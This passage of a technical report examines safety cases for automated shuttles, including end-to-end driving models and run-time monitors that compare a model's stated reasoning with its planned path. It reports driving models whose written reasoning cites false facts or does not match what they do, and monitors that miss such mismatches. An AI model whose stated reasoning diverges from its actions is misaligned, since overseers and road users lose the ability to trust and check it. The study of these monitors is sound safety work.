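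Chen and colleagues argue that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to make sure that a safety case covers everything relevant. They propose dividing development into requirements, testing and operation, and examining each step under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This grid can help a team notice that it has written nothing about a topic such as the training of its labellers. It is much less useful for finding gaps within a heading; for example, the shuttle's team could write several pages under "environment" and still omit low sun.

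### When all the evidence has the same gap

In the example of the forgotten firefighters, one omission affected the specification, the training data and the test set. Such an omission can also affect the evaluation of the monitor. Suppose eight people carry a long paper dragon through the city at a festival, with only their legs visible. If nobody on the shuttle's team has thought of this, the team won't test the monitor on it either, and every report will look good even though nobody has checked whether the monitor detects this case.

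Engineers can badly underestimate the chance that a condition is missing from all their evidence if they treat the sources as independent. Suppose the hazard analysis, the test and the evaluation of the monitor each have a 10% chance of omitting a given condition. If they are independent, the chance that all three omit it is 0.1%. If the team selects the test recordings and the monitor's anomalies from the hazard list, the chance is 10%, because any condition missing from the list is also missing from the other two.

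Burton and colleagues warn that test data are likely to share the biases of the training data. The Fraunhofer analysis describes a similar problem with monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs in pedestrian recognition. To evaluate such a monitor, engineers must be able to say which inputs are unfamiliar, and they can't do this well if their idea of what a pedestrian looks like is incomplete. Tests with synthetic images help only with the anomalies that someone decides to create.

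Evidence from a different source, such as a separate team's hazard list or a random sample of all the shuttle's encounters, is more likely to expose the gap. Local police officers and event organisers know things about the city that perception engineers don't.

Another remedy is to make the system depend less on the list. The Fraunhofer analysis suggests requiring a vehicle to detect all obstacles, whether or not they are human. A lidar-triggered brake could then stop the vehicle for the dragon without recognising the people under it. The team would have to show that the brake doesn't also stop the vehicle for steam and blown leaves.

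### Should confidence be a number?

Several researchers have tried to calculate how confident an assessor should be in a complete safety argument. They assign a degree of belief to each claim and combine the values with probability theory or related methods. Engineers must then state how much each doubt matters, and they can recalculate the result when new evidence arrives.

Salay and colleagues calculate how to divide the permitted crash rate among the patterns. If one pattern accounts for most of that rate, the developers know which part of the system to improve. Without numbers, an argument might have treated crowded scenes as a minor special case. However, the calculation mainly concerns failure rates and uses confidence intervals for only some of its claims.

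The objection is that many of the degrees of belief are personal judgements. Suppose the shuttle's safety argument depends on ten claims, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is about 60%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and fail together, the confidence is 95%. The assessor could report either figure from the same opinions, depending on whether they judge the doubts to be independent, and there may not be enough evidence to decide that.

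The number is also hard to interpret. According to the Fraunhofer analysis, engineers can measure a probability only if they know the possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. Nobody has a complete list of what can happen on a street. An engineer can calculate how likely the detector is to miss a person on a night like the recorded ones, but has no comparable basis for calculating how likely it is that someone has forgotten an important kind of night.

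The shuttle's developers should therefore give numbers for miss rates, exposure and catch rates, and show how the total changes when each assumption changes. They should describe doubts about completeness and relevance in words, next to the claims they affect. A single confidence score would make it harder to see which doubts they could settle with more recordings.

### Who checks a safety case

UN rules and European Union law rely on approval before a vehicle goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to document its safety concept. A national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the documents and tests the vehicle. UN negotiators scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based mainly on a safety case and an audited safety management system. In the EU, Implementing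 Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Approval authorities assess this evidence and audit the manufacturer's safety management.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise self-driving vehicles. The safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. For trials on public roads, the government uses a non-statutory code of practice to ask organisations to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version.

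The United States has traditionally relied on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a safety case before sale, but it can investigate and order a recall afterwards. States can set their own conditions through permits, as California did for Waymo's freeway driving.

These rules are changing quickly, so an assessor should start with the version in force on the date of the decision. Approval doesn't settle the technical questions, because an authority can audit only the evidence it receives and the tests it thinks of.

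### Questions for an assessor

- Hazard analysis: What did people outside the main team find that the team had missed?
- Accident databases: Which hazards would leave no crash record, and how did the developers look for those?
- Exclusion of unintended uses: How often did the vehicle fail to recognise an excluded condition, according to a reference that doesn't depend on its own sensors?
- Test results: What is the upper bound on missed encounters in the condition with the least data?
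- Invariance requirements: How did the network respond to changes that the developers had kept out of its training?
- Review of distributional shift: What has changed since the tests, and which old results did the developers stop using as a consequence?
- Run-time monitoring: How many of the detector's real misses did the monitor catch early enough for the vehicle to stop, and out of how many?

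## Apply the evidence to one model that drives the whole car

Suppose the developers of the invented shuttle replace its pedestrian detector, tracker and planner with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path. *SafeDrive* (2026) gives a common reason for building one, which is that errors in a chain of separate modules spread from perception to prediction and planning. Developers train all the parts of an end-to-end model together to produce a good path.

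### From images to a path

Some end-to-end models also process language, and researchers call these vision-language-action models. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 10 billion parameters. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, describe one planning step as

(c, τ) = f(o, ℓ)

Here o stands for recent camera images and the vehicle's own past motion, and ℓ is a text prompt. The model first writes a line of reasoning c, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." It then produces the path τ, a list of positions and headings for the next 6.4 seconds. The vehicle follows the start of this path, and the model plans again a tenth of a second later.

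The output doesn't include boxes around pedestrians. If the shuttle's path runs through a woman on a crossing, the engineers can't tell whether the network failed to detect her or predicted that she would stop. If she is waiting on the pavement, the correct path may be the same whether or not the network detected her.

The engineers can still count paths that would hit someone, but fewer encounters are informative. If only 2,000 of the 20,000 test encounters required the shuttle to slow down or steer, the upper bound on the failure rate in those encounters would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%, even with no failures.

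The target must also be stricter. The camera detector had lidar and radar as a back-up, and its target was set so that the three together would miss at most ten people in a million encounters. If one model uses all the sensors and nothing checks its path, the model alone must meet that limit. By the rule of three, showing that it does takes 300,000 informative encounters without a failure.

### What developers have built

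Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end but that also outputs an explicit list of objects and the road layout, so engineers can still count the pedestrians it misses. But the parts of the model also exchange learned numbers that people can't read. The path could avoid a pedestrian who is missing from the object list, or fail to avoid one who is on it, so the count of missed pedestrians doesn't limit how often the path is wrong.

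A separate layer in the car then checks each path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and "non-negotiable", and says it compares paths with physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is itself based on AI, so it needs its own evidence. According to the 2025 post, the part of the model that generates paths also generates signals for validating them. If those signals omit a pedestrian, the check may miss the pedestrian too. Neither post explains how much the layer depends on these signals.

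NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software pairs an end-to-end system with a safety-certified system for perception and planning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to the company, the end-to-end system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a person must still watch the road.

NVIDIA also says that Alpamayo runs on the end-to-end side. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* instead reports that NVIDIA offers Alpamayo as a large "teacher", which developers compress into a smaller model for use in a car. Waymo also trains smaller networks to imitate larger ones. An assessor should ask which network was tested, because results for the teacher may not hold for the smaller copy.

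### Hazards, invariance and changes in wording

The shuttle's engineers have no separate detector to examine, so they define hazards by the path, such as reaching a person's position while the person is there or slowing too late to stop. Their STPA diagram now has a single box in place of the detector, tracker and planner, so merging the child with a parked car and deleting the woman behind a lamp post now look like the same failure. Passengers' instructions add new hazards, such as an order to reverse when someone is standing behind the shuttle.

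Invariance requirements also need a different form. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) requires a robot's path to stay within a set distance of the original when a synonym replaces a word in its instruction. On a street, the shuttle might safely wait behind a parked van or drive round it, and the two paths could be 30 m apart after six seconds. A half-metre tolerance would reject this difference but accept a path that runs 40 cm closer to a cyclist. The engineers should instead require both paths to meet the same safety conditions, such as a minimum distance from every person.

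*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scores driving by whether it meets explicit conditions rather than by its distance from one correct path. It tests a model twice in the same simulated scene with conflicting but feasible instructions, such as to turn left or to go straight on. There were 64 pairs of instructions, each in three wordings, so each of the six models drove 192 pairs of runs. In 93.2% of the successful runs, the model failed when given the other instruction in the pair. Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded in 31 of its 384 runs, but carried out both instructions in only 2 of the 192 pairs.

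In a second test, on reconstructed real streets, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road in 60 runs, but it did not complete any pair. A good driving score is therefore poor evidence that a vehicle will do what its passenger asks. With only 60 runs, the true rate of collisions or road departures could also be as high as about 5%. The runs came from only 23 scenes.

Distributional shift can also come from the instructions. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) repeated the same simulated routes and changed only the wording of the instructions. The table gives average driving scores, which combine route progress with penalties for violations. Higher scores are better.

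| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Misspelt or oddly typed | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

On the full routes, LMDrive's score improved by 9.4 points with misspelt instructions from fixed templates, but fell by 5.0 points when the language model GPT-4o wrote the misspelt instructions. The averages have no confidence intervals, so individual differences may be partly due to chance. With vague instructions, BEVDriver had fewer penalties on the full routes, but it completed only 32% of the distance, down from 60%. A vehicle that covers less distance has less opportunity to break rules, so violations alone aren't a reliable measure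 of safety.

The shuttle's team could avoid most of this problem by giving passengers a button for each stop instead of accepting spoken instructions. If the shuttle does accept spoken instructions, the team's review of distributional shift must cover what passengers actually say.

### The safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo is a research model that drives from camera images and follows instructions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for it, focused on those instructions, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. Their hazard analysis combines five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, with nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They ask what happens when each function fails, rate the risk and derive safety goals. They also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the vehicle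 carries out a harmless instruction.

The argument's top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The stated context is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Two reusable argument patterns cover how SimLingo handles instructions. One supports the claim that it rejects dangerous instructions, the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones, and both divide the claim by driving situation. The argument needs both because a vehicle could meet the first claim by rejecting every instruction, or the second by accepting every instruction.

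The procedure is to find a suitable item among SimLingo's existing documents and outputs for each lowest-level goal and attach it as evidence. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues expect the goals to reveal missing requirements, but the procedure has no step for evidence against a goal.

You et al. gave six models, including SimLingo, six requests each that conflicted with safety or feasibility. The models responded correctly in three of the 36 trials, each time by refusing, and in none of the 24 trials that called for a safe fallback or a restricted version of the request. Not all the failures were dangerous. LMDrive stayed safe in five of its six trials but gave a correct refusal in only two. Still, an engineer should record this result as a defeater beside the claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.

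The nine situations describe what the vehicle is doing and leave out light and weather. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues also defer ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting sensor inputs and the handling of uncertainty to later work. Reversing is dangerous only if something is in the way, so SimLingo can reliably reject an order to reverse only if it detects the person behind the car. The claim about instructions therefore depends on evidence that the model detects people, which is the kind of evidence the engineers lost when they removed the pedestrian detector.

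### Compare the path with the stated reasoning

When a model explains its plan, a monitor can compare the explanation with the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested this on 150 pairs of reasoning and path from Alpamayo 1.5, collected in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. They first judged whether the reasoning alone cited facts visible in the images, proposed a safe manoeuvre and connected the two logically.

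A third of the explanations failed. Of these 50 failed explanations, 43 cited something false or unsupported, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasoning about following another vehicle was reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. The simplest monitor translated the text and the path into fixed labels and compared them. The others used an AI model to judge whether the two matched, based either on the planned positions alone or on those plus the vehicle's position relative to its lane. In one case, the text described a small move to the left around a rubbish bin. The vehicle did move left relative to its lane, but the path ended 6.6 m to the right of its original heading because the road curved right.

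| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms on matching pairs, of 74 | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | Alarms on safe paths, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, positions only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |

Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their reasoning, so even a perfect monitor of this type would not flag them. The original 150 pairs contained another eight unsafe paths, whose reasoning was unreliable. People removed those pairs before the test, but a vehicle would have to do this itself.

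The best monitor also raised alarms on 20% of safe paths. At ten plans a second, that would be two false alarms every second. Ordinary driving may produce fewer, because Yu, Feng and Elbaum chose the scenes for variety. In a test with a small language model as judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

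Speed is another limit. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds per pair. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds, long enough for the vehicle to make 38 new plans. The study didn't time Claude Opus 5.5. It also relied on one person to label most of the pairs. No monitor controlled a vehicle, so it is unknown whether acting on the alarms would prevent accidents.

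The stated reasoning may also have little to do with the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum cite an experiment in which the reasoning influenced driving in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION. Changes in the reasoning may still be a useful warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added disturbances such as noise and fog to an earlier Alpamayo model's camera images in 1,996 scenarios. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the reasoning changed as when it stayed the same.

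The most dangerous case for the shuttle is when the model's reasoning and path share the same mistake. If the model writes "keep going, the road is clear" and drives towards a man lying in the road, the reasoning matches the path, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor needs its own information about the road to detect that the sentence is false.

### Is a separate check necessary?

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's record of more than 200 million driverless miles is only indirect support for its validation layer, since it shows how well the whole car drives and not what the layer contributes. The layer also did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway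 lanes in autumn 2026.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Argus*. They added a hazard monitor and a fallback controller to three end-to-end systems. In tests on two benchmarks, this prevented up to 64% of safety violations. Argus compares the planned path with the predicted movement of other road users, so it needs information about those road users as well as the path.

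The opposing view is that testing the whole system can be enough, because what matters is whether the vehicle hits anyone. The best evidence for this view is crash statistics. Teoh and colleagues found, without examining any component, that Waymo's cars had far fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. A system can also be dangerous even when individual components test well. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman in time, but the software failed to use that detection. Even Waymo says there is no substitute for driverless miles, and it relies on simulations in which other road users react to the car.

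This position is harder to defend for a new model, because a retrained network may drive differently and collecting a new crash record for it takes tens of millions of miles. Simulation is faster, but engineers must show that failures in simulation predict failures on the street. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public safety evidence for end-to-end systems still consists of benchmark results.

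An independent check would greatly reduce the testing the shuttle needs. Suppose the team adds a brake with its own lidar. The team could test the model on 3,000 informative encounters and the brake on 300 staged ones. If neither fails, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.1% and 1%. Their product is ten failures in a million, the limit that would otherwise require 300,000 encounters.

The multiplication is valid only if the model and the brake fail independently, so the team should also test the brake in the conditions where the model performs worst. The calculation shows why safety is much easier to demonstrate with an independent check, though it doesn't prove that a single model can't be safe.

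The developers could keep the end-to-end model, since *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that a run-time check can constrain the paths a learned planner proposes. To brake for a person, the check must detect an obstacle, so the engineers would again have missed detections to count.
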